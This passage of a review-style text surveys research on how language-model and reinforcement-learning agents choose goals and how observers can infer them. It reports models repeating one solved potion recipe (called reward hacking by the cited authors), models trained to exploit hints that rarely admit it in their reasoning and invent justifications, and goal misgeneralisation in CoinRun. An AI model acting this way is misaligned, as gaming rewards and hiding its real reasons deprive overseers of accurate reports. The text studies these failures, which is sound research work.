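In most of the experiments so far, agents learned their skills from scratch as rewards changed their networks. An agent that runs on a finished language model starts with a network that was trained on text describing many human goals and later trained to follow instructions. In the studies below, the model's weights never change, so the agent can keep what it learns only in its prompt (the text the model reads before each reply) or in files it can reread later. The studies therefore measure which goals a model tends to choose, rather than how well a rule for choosing goals trains an agent.

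### How people choose among goals

People are a natural comparison for language-model agents. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) had 175 university students play an alchemy game with six potions. Each potion needed two or four ingredients in the right order. On each turn, players picked a potion, added ingredients, and saw whether the flask filled. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, they had 144 turns to make whatever they liked. In a surprise test, they were then asked to make each potion four times without feedback. Players earned nothing extra for learning recipes.

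Ordinary learning progress is of little use early in this game, because a player's success rate stays at zero until the first full flask. But every failed attempt rules out a recipe, much as each wrong number brings someone closer to opening a combination lock. The researchers call this latent learning progress. For a potion g that the player hasn't solved, they define it as

LLP(g) = 1 − (sequences tried ÷ sequences possible)

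and it drops to 0 once the player finds the recipe. Despite the name, a high value means that most of the search still lies ahead. There are 12 possible sequences for a two-ingredient potion and 24 for a four-ingredient one.

The researchers then fitted a formula to each player's choices. A potion's value is a weighted sum of the player's recent success with it and its LLP, and the chance of choosing the potion is proportional to the exponential of that value. The average weights were about −4 for success and −3 for LLP. For three two-ingredient potions, these weights give:

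| Potion | Recent success | LLP | Value | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 1 | 0 | −4 | 3% |
| 9 of 12 sequences tried | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 82% |
| 2 of 12 sequences tried | 0 | 0.83 | −2.5 | 14% |

So a typical player finishes the nearly solved potion and then moves on. This formula accounted for an estimated 63% of players, and a version with ordinary learning progress accounted for 12%. Ordinary learning progress matters in other settings. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), people chose among four activities of different difficulty, and both success rate and learning progress influenced their choices.

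Unlike the others, eight of the 175 players kept making a few potions they had already solved. They succeeded on 67% of their free turns, but their success rate fell to 46% on the surprise test. Eight people are too few to draw strong conclusions from, but most language models played the same game in a more extreme version of this style.

### Language models in the same game

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models. Four were general-purpose, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. In the prompt, the researchers explained the rules, listed the potions and every earlier attempt, and asked which potion the model would like to create. Neither the people nor the models knew a test was coming.

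The researchers measured success, repetition, the preference for easy potions, and the entropy of each player's choices. With six potions, entropy is 1.79 if a player picks them all equally often and 0 if the player always picks the same one. A player who strays to one other potion on 4 of the 144 turns scores about 0.13. The table gives averages:

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
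|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on free turns | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Success on the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Same potion as the turn before | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one easy recipe and kept using it. Their median test score was 17%, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, which is a little harsh, since nobody had asked the models to learn every recipe and repeating a known one is a sensible way to fill flasks. Most of the students, however, tried to learn every recipe without being asked.

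Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its choices without succeeding. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. It chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, which resembles the human result only by chance, because the figure depends on which potion was listed first. The model gave valid answers throughout. Its success rate on free turns rose to 45% when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves, but was only 17% with nonsense words. The other models' results changed little in either version.

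Runs of the same model also differed less in what they learned than people did. The standard deviation of test scores was 32 percentage points for people and between 3 and 12 for the models. Success on free turns, however, varied more between runs of GPT-5 and Qwen3 than between people, presumably because some runs never found a recipe to repeat.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and like many people it went back through all six recipes in a regular cycle after learning them. But it learned nearly everything in nearly every run, so it didn't reproduce the students' range from confused beginners to experts. It also rarely tested ingredients in the order listed, a habit common among the students.

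### Reasoning, personas and a real screen

Asking models for up to 100 words of reasoning before each answer mostly strengthened their existing behavior. GPT-5's success on free turns rose to 99%, but it now repeated the previous potion 98% of the time and still scored only 32% on the test. Qwen3 changed more, repeating potions 69% of the time instead of 94% and doubling its test score to 38%. Gemini switched potions more often than people did.

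The researchers also told three of the models to respond as a university student taking part for course credit. This barely affected GPT-5 or Qwen3, but it made Gemini behave less like people in one respect. Gemini went through about ten full cycles of the potions on average, compared with two for people.

The text format might have helped or hurt the models, so the researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play through a web page like the one the students had used. GPT-5.4 ran at a medium reasoning setting, whereas GPT-5 had used the minimum in the main experiment. It repeated the previous potion 84% of the time, often with the same ingredients even when they had just failed, and scored 18% on the test. Trouble reading the screen may have caused some of these failures, but the text format alone clearly doesn't explain the narrow choices.

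Molinaro and colleagues tried one more game, in which players fill nets with crab, octopus or fish and lose the contents of a net if they switch animals. People tend to stick with an animal for too long. Gemini and Qwen3 did so to a similar degree, and GPT-5 to a greater degree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched animals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Centaur switched too readily. The human data for this game were public, so Gemini may have been trained on them. The game also awards points for full nets, so it tests persistence more than free choice.

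These findings are a reason for caution about systems such as OMNI, which use a language model to predict what people find interesting. However, choosing a potion is not the same task as predicting what would interest someone else.

### Thirty hours on an island

The widest range of self-chosen goals comes from *Is this machine playing?*, which put thirteen agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no score and no assigned task. Each agent was a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7. It received positions, shapes and colours as text, and could move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring.

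Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the model's context. The agent kept only its files, including one for past events and one for techniques and knowledge. If it stopped, an automatic message told it to continue "doing whatever you want to do".

The agents stacked towers, climbed, drew pictures on the ground with cubes, and used the ring as a basketball hoop. They also ran experiments. To test its hypothesis that a block thrown in mid-jump keeps the jump's speed, one agent compared throws from the air and from the ground with the same settings. It then predicted that a throw made while falling would go lower, and confirmed it.

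The thirteen runs began identically but soon diverged. Eight agents reached the Spire, the island's highest point. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform. Its notes listed as "verified" the false claim that jumping was useless for climbing, along with advice not to waste time on it. This mistake led the agent to rule out goals that required climbing. Instead, it drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. An agent that explored at random would probably have tried jumping onto a platform eventually.

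To find out whether the 30 hours had taught the agents anything, the researchers gave them four tasks they hadn't practised for, with an hour for each. They compared them with thirteen identical agents whose memory files were empty:

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
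| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Height of the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Nearly all the experienced agents had discovered this, and one built 16 towers.

Because the model's weights were the same in both groups, the difference had to come from the files. The researchers checked this by deleting particular pieces of knowledge from three agents' notes and running each edited agent five times on every task:

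- **Agent 2** lost every mention of making cubes with the rock. Its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores didn't change.
- **Agent 1** lost the mid-jump throw. It took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but it placed more objects there, apparently because it went back to carrying them up.
- **Agent 7** lost a false belief that towers have to be built by throwing blocks. Its tallest towers got taller.

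These edits are good evidence that written notes carried the skills, but they come from three hand-picked agents, so they don't show how often notes help or harm in general. The comparison also doesn't show whether free choice was a good use of the 30 hours, since agents that spent the same time on assigned exercises might have learned as much or more. But an assigned exercise could hardly have included the mid-jump throw that six agents discovered, because the island's designers hadn't known it was possible.

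### Did the agents explore because someone told them to?

Each agent's files described it as a "naturally curious" character that got bored easily and loved learning new things. Because this description could explain much of the behaviour, the researchers ran five more agents without it and with a system prompt cut down to a few practical details. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

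The curious character therefore wasn't necessary, but other encouragement remained. The agents still received an automatic message not to stop. The template for the knowledge file still had a label for hypotheses, with instructions to note what would confirm or refute them, which encourages experiments. The list of commands still included jumping and throwing. The hourly reset also mattered, because in earlier trials agents slowed down after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. With only five agents and a fixed list of activities, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of the character.

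Changing the model made a much bigger difference than removing the character. Five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6 did far less, even with the full description. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded drawing on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the software may account for part of the difference.

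An instruction to be curious had more effect on a small model. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The agent proposes a task, carries it out and saves a summary for the next run. It explored the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones.

Without a user's request, this agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent also repeated tasks when it hadn't recorded finishing them. Saving the task, the actions and the outcome together gave the most varied choices. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent complied in the next run, but it didn't save the request and soon returned to its earlier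 kinds of task. The paper describes these patterns without counting them, so it's hard to tell how strong they were.

### Other agents without a task

Later studies make the island look unusual. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of records from imaginary public services, such as a city budget or a hospital's staffing plan. The records contained problems that needed attention. The prompts were as open as "Do what you want," and each agent had up to 50 turns.

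The agents read the records in 97% of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. The share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although much of what Apertus wrote was filler. Most of the ten models were small or fairly old by late 2026, so current models may produce something more often.

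The ten models didn't produce more when given a folder of records than they had in an empty environment, where they produced something in 16% of runs. An interesting environment apparently isn't enough on its own to make a model set itself a project.

What models choose also depends on the kind of output they produce. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 models write 20 essays each on any subject. A language model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common topics. When given tools, the same models chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models also did more. An earlier study, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), ran agents in a continuous loop with no task and found patterns that were consistent across runs.

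Activity alone doesn't show that an agent has chosen a goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through household, science and shopping tasks. The agents could still act, because their earlier steps and the available actions gave them something to continue. An agent that keeps reading files after a prompt such as "Do what you want" may likewise be continuing from its earlier steps and the actions available to it.

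### Why the potion game and the island disagree

The potion game found narrow, repetitive choices and the island found varied ones. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Potion game | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Available goals | Six, from a list | Anything the agent could think of and build |
| Feedback | A full or empty flask after each attempt | None, unless the agent made its own test |
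| Instructions | Rules of the game, then a request for a choice | A curious character in most runs, and a message to keep going |
| Memory | A record of every attempt | Notes that the agent wrote and organised |
| Main models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, Centaur | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Measure of variety | How evenly the agent spread 144 choices | How many kinds of activity appeared in 30 hours |

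Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most informative case because it was tested in both settings. With the potions, it fixated on the first item in the list. On the island, where thirteen Sonnet agents ran for ten hours, it invented rules and returned to old activities in new forms, though less than Opus 4.7 did. Because the same model looked rigid in one setting and playful in the other, the choice of model alone can't explain why the results disagree.

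The feedback is a likely reason. A potion either works or doesn't, so a model that has learned in training to give correct answers can keep being correct by repeating one that works. The island offers no such answer to repeat. The length of the record probably isn't the cause, because the models' choice of goals hardly changed when Molinaro and colleagues let them see only the last 12 to 120 turns.

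The model still matters within each setting. Gemini cycled through the potions while GPT-5 stuck to one, and Opus 4.7 did far more on the island than GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7's play score, assigned by a language-model judge, was also about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company.

Part of the disagreement comes from how goals are counted. Agent 12's 25 drawings count as one goal repeated 25 times if each is labelled "draw a figure", but as 25 different goals if the labels are specific, such as "draw an anchor" and "draw a butterfly". The potion game has no finer level of labels, since making a green potion twice is the same goal twice. An island agent could also spend an hour on one tower and still add to its total of activities later, whereas a potion player who did the equivalent would score as repetitive.

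Running Opus 4.7 in the potion game and GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on the island would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setting. The percentages describe only the model versions tested. Newer models have come out since both studies, and their choices could differ as much as Gemini's did from GPT-5's.

### Do these goals count as intrinsically motivated?

The island agents did have goals in the full sense. One agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks and recorded 50 successful cycles. It then noticed that the test had taken 2.4 seconds, while a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The program had been grabbing the blocks just after releasing them. The agent cancelled its record and tried again with a stricter test. It had chosen the goal, judged the result and corrected its own goal-achievement function. This example doesn't show whether the agent's stated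 aims generally match its behaviour.

Intrinsic motivation is harder to establish, since Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition requires a comparison of information. DECSTR, the block-stacking agent, uses a formula to choose goals based on its success rates. Neither the potion game nor the island has such a formula, and no reward changes the model.

However, an agent can make the comparison in words. At the start of one hour, Agent 12 read its list of past drawings and picked a shape that wasn't on it. In doing so it followed a novelty rule that nobody had programmed. This is some reason to call the choice intrinsically motivated, but the rule could equally come from stories about how curious people behave, or from the description of a character who gets bored easily.

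Choices can also reveal a motive when the process behind them is hidden. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues used people's choices to detect latent learning progress. GPT-5 and Qwen3 mostly chose a potion they had already solved, which offers neither novelty nor progress, so neither motive explains most of their choices. Gemini's choices looked more human. Fitting them with the formula used for people would show whether progress explains them too.

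*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that being trained and prompted by a developer doesn't rule out a model having goals of its own. Every autonomous system starts with goals that a designer or evolution gave it, and an agent is a system that develops further ones. A capuchin monkey, for example, needs food from birth and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. Cracking things open serves the need for food, so it is extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition. An agent can therefore develop its own goals without being intrinsically motivated. An island agent that builds towers because a message told it to keep going may be an example.

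The island study argues that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, since the world was new and the agents learned from it. This is a good argument that they learned, but we can infer less from it about why they acted, because an agent that was only imitating a curious explorer would also find out what the rock does. The study describes the behaviour as play without identifying the mechanism behind it or claiming that the agents enjoy anything. For now, "self-chosen" is a safer description of these goals than "intrinsically motivated". Better evidence of intrinsic motivation would come from an agent whose choices followed its own progress when nothing in its prompt, notes or automatic messages encouraged it to explore.

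## Can an observer tell what the agent is trying to do?

To know what an agent is trying to do, an observer must be able to read its goal, and the agent must actually be pursuing that goal. An agent can display a readable goal without pursuing it. A robot's screen might show "pick up the blue mug" while its arm reaches for the red one.

### How readable is each kind of goal?

The form of a goal determines how much an observer can learn before the agent moves.

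| Form of the goal | What an observer can read | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence, such as "pick up the key" | The outcome, in ordinary words | Anything the sentence leaves out, such as which key |
| A coordinate, such as (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) | An exact target, for someone who knows what the numbers measure | Why the target matters |
| An image decoded from RIG's goal vector | A picture of the whole scene | Which parts of the picture matter |
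| A DIAYN skill number, such as 7 | Nothing until the observer has watched the skill | What the skill will look like somewhere new |
| A novelty reward with no goal | Which states currently earn the most reward | Where the agent is heading |

Sentences are the easiest goals to read, but not the most precise. Someone who knows the axes can tell from a coordinate, to within a few centimetres, where a robot should leave a box, and few sentences are that exact. A decoded image can mislead. If it shows a robot arm beside an open door, most people will assume the goal is to have the door open, but RIG's reward depends on the whole vector, so the arm's position may matter just as much.

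In L-AMIGo, a teacher network proposes goals to a student network as sentences, so an observer can read them and follow how they change during training. Mu and colleagues plotted these changes. In a maze where the task is to fetch a ball from a locked room, the teacher first proposed opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours. After the student had discovered keys, the teacher proposed picking them up and putting them in certain places. It ended with "pick up the ball", which was the task itself.

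The goals came in a messier order in the dungeon task, where the agent must kill a minotaur with a wand. The teacher first proposed useless goals, such as finding staircases and slings, and at one point throwing stones at the minotaur, which doesn't work. Later goals involved the wand, then killing the minotaur, and finally seeing its corpse. An observer could have spotted the stone-throwing phase from the list of goals alone. The original AMIGo's goals also move recognisably from squares near the start to squares behind doors, but an observer can't tell from a square whether the agent should throw a stone there or use a wand.

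Even a novelty reward is easier for an observer to understand when it applies to messages. In L-NovelD, the reward for "open the door" fell quickly in the ball task, while the rewards stayed high for "pick up the ball" and for putting the key next to the ball, an action that is rare but useless. An observer can tell from these rewards what would currently earn the agent a bonus, but still has to guess which of these things it will do next.

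### Inferring a goal from behaviour

If an agent has no readable goal, an observer can work backwards from what it does. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by comparing possible reward functions according to how well they explain the agent's behaviour. In its probabilistic form, the method uses Bayes' rule:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · p(R)

Here τ is the observed behaviour, p(R) is how plausible the reward function R seemed beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave this way. A common choice is to make p(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), which allows for an agent that usually does well on R but sometimes makes mistakes.

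Suppose an observer thinks a game character is equally likely to be trying to collect a coin or to reach the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is somewhere in the middle, a character trying to collect it would miss it in 5% of levels, and one trying to reach the end would miss it in 45%. If the character misses the coin in such a level, the probability that it is trying to reach the end rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both goals lead to the same behavior, so the observer can't tell which one the character has, however many levels they watch.

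Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this problem experimental unidentifiability in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. New situations, such as a level with the coin in the middle, can resolve it, but they can't resolve representational unidentifiability, which arises because some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, don't affect behaviour. An observer who only wants to predict the agent can ignore such changes.

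An observer who can design new situations can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including that the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. If such an agent walks into a dead end in a maze, it may have a different goal from the one the observer expected, or it may have the expected goal and navigate poorly.

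Behaviour can still be orderly enough to reveal preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, in most cases followed by a second coloured shape. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 attempts per pair. From the choices they gave every object a score, so that

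P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If one object scores 1 point higher than another, the agent picks it about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent picked more often in 89.7% of the other pairs, although training had not required the agent to choose consistently between objects.

Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second, and reversing the order of training could change what they preferred. So if an agent practises many goals in turn, an observer who knows only its latest goal may not know what else it will go after.

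### Decoding a goal from the network

An observer with access to the network can look for the goal in its activations, the numbers the network computes from an input. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the position of a piece of cheese in a maze. They could steer which goal the network pursued by changing a single activation. This is stronger evidence than finding the position alone, because it shows that the activation affects behaviour. They also concluded that the network pursued different goals in different contexts, so no single label would have described it.

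Arghal and colleagues combined decoding with tests of behaviour in a language-model agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The agent chose the best move less often in grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agent were trying to reach the goal square rather than following a habit such as "go right".

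The researchers then trained probes, small networks that predict something about the grid from the model's activations. Their best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, but represented walls poorly. On average, 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded by the probe, so many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been errors about where things were.

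Probes could also predict some of the agent's plan. Just before the model started its written reasoning, a probe predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5%. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted all five of its next moves only 7.3% of the time, though guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The map became harder to decode after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%.

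Arghal and colleagues also added a key to some grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent fetched it and succeeded every time. In another version there was no door, so the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts. It made few wrong moves in these grids, and 75% of them were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key 67.3% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference between the paths would collect it about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these attempts, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

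The prompt gave the agent one goal, and "reach the goal square" describes most of what it did. But the agent was also drawn to the key, which the prompt doesn't explain. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Their probes don't settle this, and they found it hard to change the agent's behaviour through its activations. When they swapped in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved, this had an effect only if they did it in every layer at once, so information that a probe can find in one layer doesn't necessarily control the next move.

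### Ambiguous sentences and faulty success checks

A readable goal can mislead an observer about what the agent will do, even when the agent achieves it. "Put the red block near the green one" doesn't specify which block should move or how close they must be. A person may expect the agent to slide the red block across the table, while the agent moves the green one instead.

If the success check is faulty, the goal's label doesn't accurately describe what the agent is trying to do. For example, an agent with the goal "grow red plant" will just hold water over the plant if that is what earns the reward. An observer can find this error by checking whether the plant grew, but not by rereading the label.

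### Policies that ignore their goals

An agent may also receive a clear goal and make little use of it. Du and colleagues trained two versions of ELLM's agent, which earns rewards for achieving goals that a language model suggests. Only one version received the suggestions as input, but both earned rewards under the same rule. During pretraining, before the agents had a task, the version that saw the goals did not perform significantly better. The researchers suggest that an agent without the goals might infer them from context. When a tree is in view, "chop tree" is a likely suggestion, so the agent can learn to chop trees without reading the suggestion.

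This second agent couldn't see the language model's suggestions, so swapping "chop tree" for "attack cow" would not have changed its next action. An observer would still often find that its actions matched the suggestions, because the scene influenced both the language model and the agent.

Seeing the goals did matter later, when Du and colleagues used the trained agents to guide a new agent through specific tasks in Crafter. Agents that could read goals received the list of subgoals for each task and gave better guidance. In the tidying environment Housekeep, however, agents that could read goals consistently did worse as soon as training on the final task began. ELLM encodes all its current suggestions as one string, so changing a single goal changes the whole embedding. The researchers think the agents had to learn what the new embeddings meant.

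The same problem occurs in robots that follow instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), Lian, Yu and colleagues describe robot data in which people repeat one task in each scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is nearly always "open the cabinet". They trained a policy without instructions, and it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same policy with instructions. In the LIBERO-Goal tasks, where one scene can call for several tasks, the policy succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts without instructions, compared with 97.4% with them.

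They explain this with the conditional mutual information between instruction and action, which measures how much the instruction affects the action once the scene is known:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the action, v is the camera image, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four instructions are equally likely in a scene, H(ℓ | v) is 2 bits, and the instruction can make a large difference. If the scene always comes with the same instruction, H(ℓ | v) is 0. The instruction then adds no information beyond v, so training doesn't teach the policy to use language. The same reasoning would explain ELLM's result, since its suggestions depend on what the agent can see.

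Lian and colleagues changed the training to favour actions that reveal which instruction the robot received. Task success on one simulated benchmark rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, but this doesn't directly measure whether the robot would switch targets when told to.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did measure this. They took four robot policies that succeeded in at least 98% of attempts at a set of simulated tasks. Keeping each scene the same, they changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They also tested two of the policies on real robots. The table shows which object the robot tried to take after the change:

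| Policy | Setting | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The policies did respond to language. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, success at the original tasks fell to between 49% and 87%. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, probes could also identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the activations. But someone who decoded the goal from these networks would usually have been wrong to conclude that the new object was the robot's target.

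These robots learned from demonstrations and follow other people's goals, so the percentages don't apply to agents that choose their own. The same cause could affect those agents, though, because an agent that always practises the same goal in the same kind of scene has little incentive to learn what the goal means.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can receive accurate rewards throughout training and still learn to pursue something else. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on varied levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the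 end of the level.

Success rates can hide what an agent is trying to do. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins because they were in its way. The small difference may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A further test shows how hard it can be to name the goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level. A visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An observer relying on the critic would therefore expect the agent to stop at the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent kept going right through it all 114 times it got there. The goal "move right" therefore predicts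 the agent's behaviour better than "reach the wall", which fits the critic's estimates, or "get the coin", which was the intended goal.

They distinguish such a failure from incompetence by asking whether an agent's behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some reward function or by a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent that went to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and a 6.7% probability for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

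More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that favour levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. A level where running right misses the coin has high regret, so these methods give the agent more practice on it. They worked better than choosing levels at random, though not in every case.

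It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape. In either case, a label such as "go to the yellow line" would have been accurate throughout training, but an observer couldn't have used it to predict which object the agent would choose.

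### Does written reasoning reveal the goal?

Language-model agents offer another source of evidence, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. If that reasoning described what drove each choice, an observer could read it to learn what the agent was trying to do. Researchers have mostly tested this with exam questions. They add a hint about the answer to the question, pick out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

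In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 did so in 39%. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead.

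The questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to reason in writing. Anthropic notes that a harder task might force a model to write down what it is really relying on. The test is also artificial, since exam questions don't normally contain hints.

Reasoning models may still describe what influenced their answers more faithfully than other language models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, though the study used only one type of hint. The text an observer reads can also matter, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a gap in faithfulness between the reasoning of open-weight models and their final answers.

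Even when every step of the reasoning is relevant, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by restarting a model's reasoning from that step 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, using much the same words each time. The first check made no difference, but the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

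Language models that read the reasoning were poor at picking out the steps that mattered. Models trained to do this did better, mainly when the final answer was wrong. In a separate test on moral judgments, 58% of responses contained at least one step that mattered, but only 15% did when the prompt included a hint. With a hint, the model had usually settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. These experiments used small models, so the numbers may differ for larger ones.

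Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, look inside the network instead. Their method, VERITAS, describes the model's internal computation in words at each step of the reasoning, and a classifier uses these descriptions to detect where the written reasoning stops matching the computation.

The evidence from hints in exam questions is indirect for agents that choose their own goals, because a hint isn't a goal. It bears more on an agent's reasons than on its immediate aims. If an agent on the simulated island wrote that it was building a tower out of curiosity, an observer could see whether it built the tower, but that wouldn't show whether curiosity was the reason. In the potion game, Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite potion was the first on the list in every run. Researchers could shuffle the list and check whether the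 model still chose the first potion, and whether its reasoning ever mentioned the order.

### A test: change only the goal

The experiment of Jiang and colleagues suggests a general test for any agent that takes a goal as input, whether the goal is a sentence or not:

1. **Pick a scene.** It should allow at least two goals that the agent can achieve.
2. **Run the agent with one goal.** Repeat the attempt many times from the same starting state, with learning switched off.
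3. **Change only the goal.** For RIG this means a different image vector, for DIAYN a different skill number, and for a language-model agent a different goal sentence in an otherwise identical prompt.
4. **Record what happens.** Use an independent check of the outcome, not the agent's own success check.

To run this test on an agent that samples its own goals, the researcher has to override the sampler. The test doesn't apply to an agent driven only by a novelty reward, because that agent has no goal input to change.

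Suppose two robots face a red mug and a blue mug, and each makes 100 attempts with each goal. These numbers are invented:

| Robot | Goal | Took red mug | Took blue mug | Took neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | "Pick up the red mug" | 92 | 3 | 5 |
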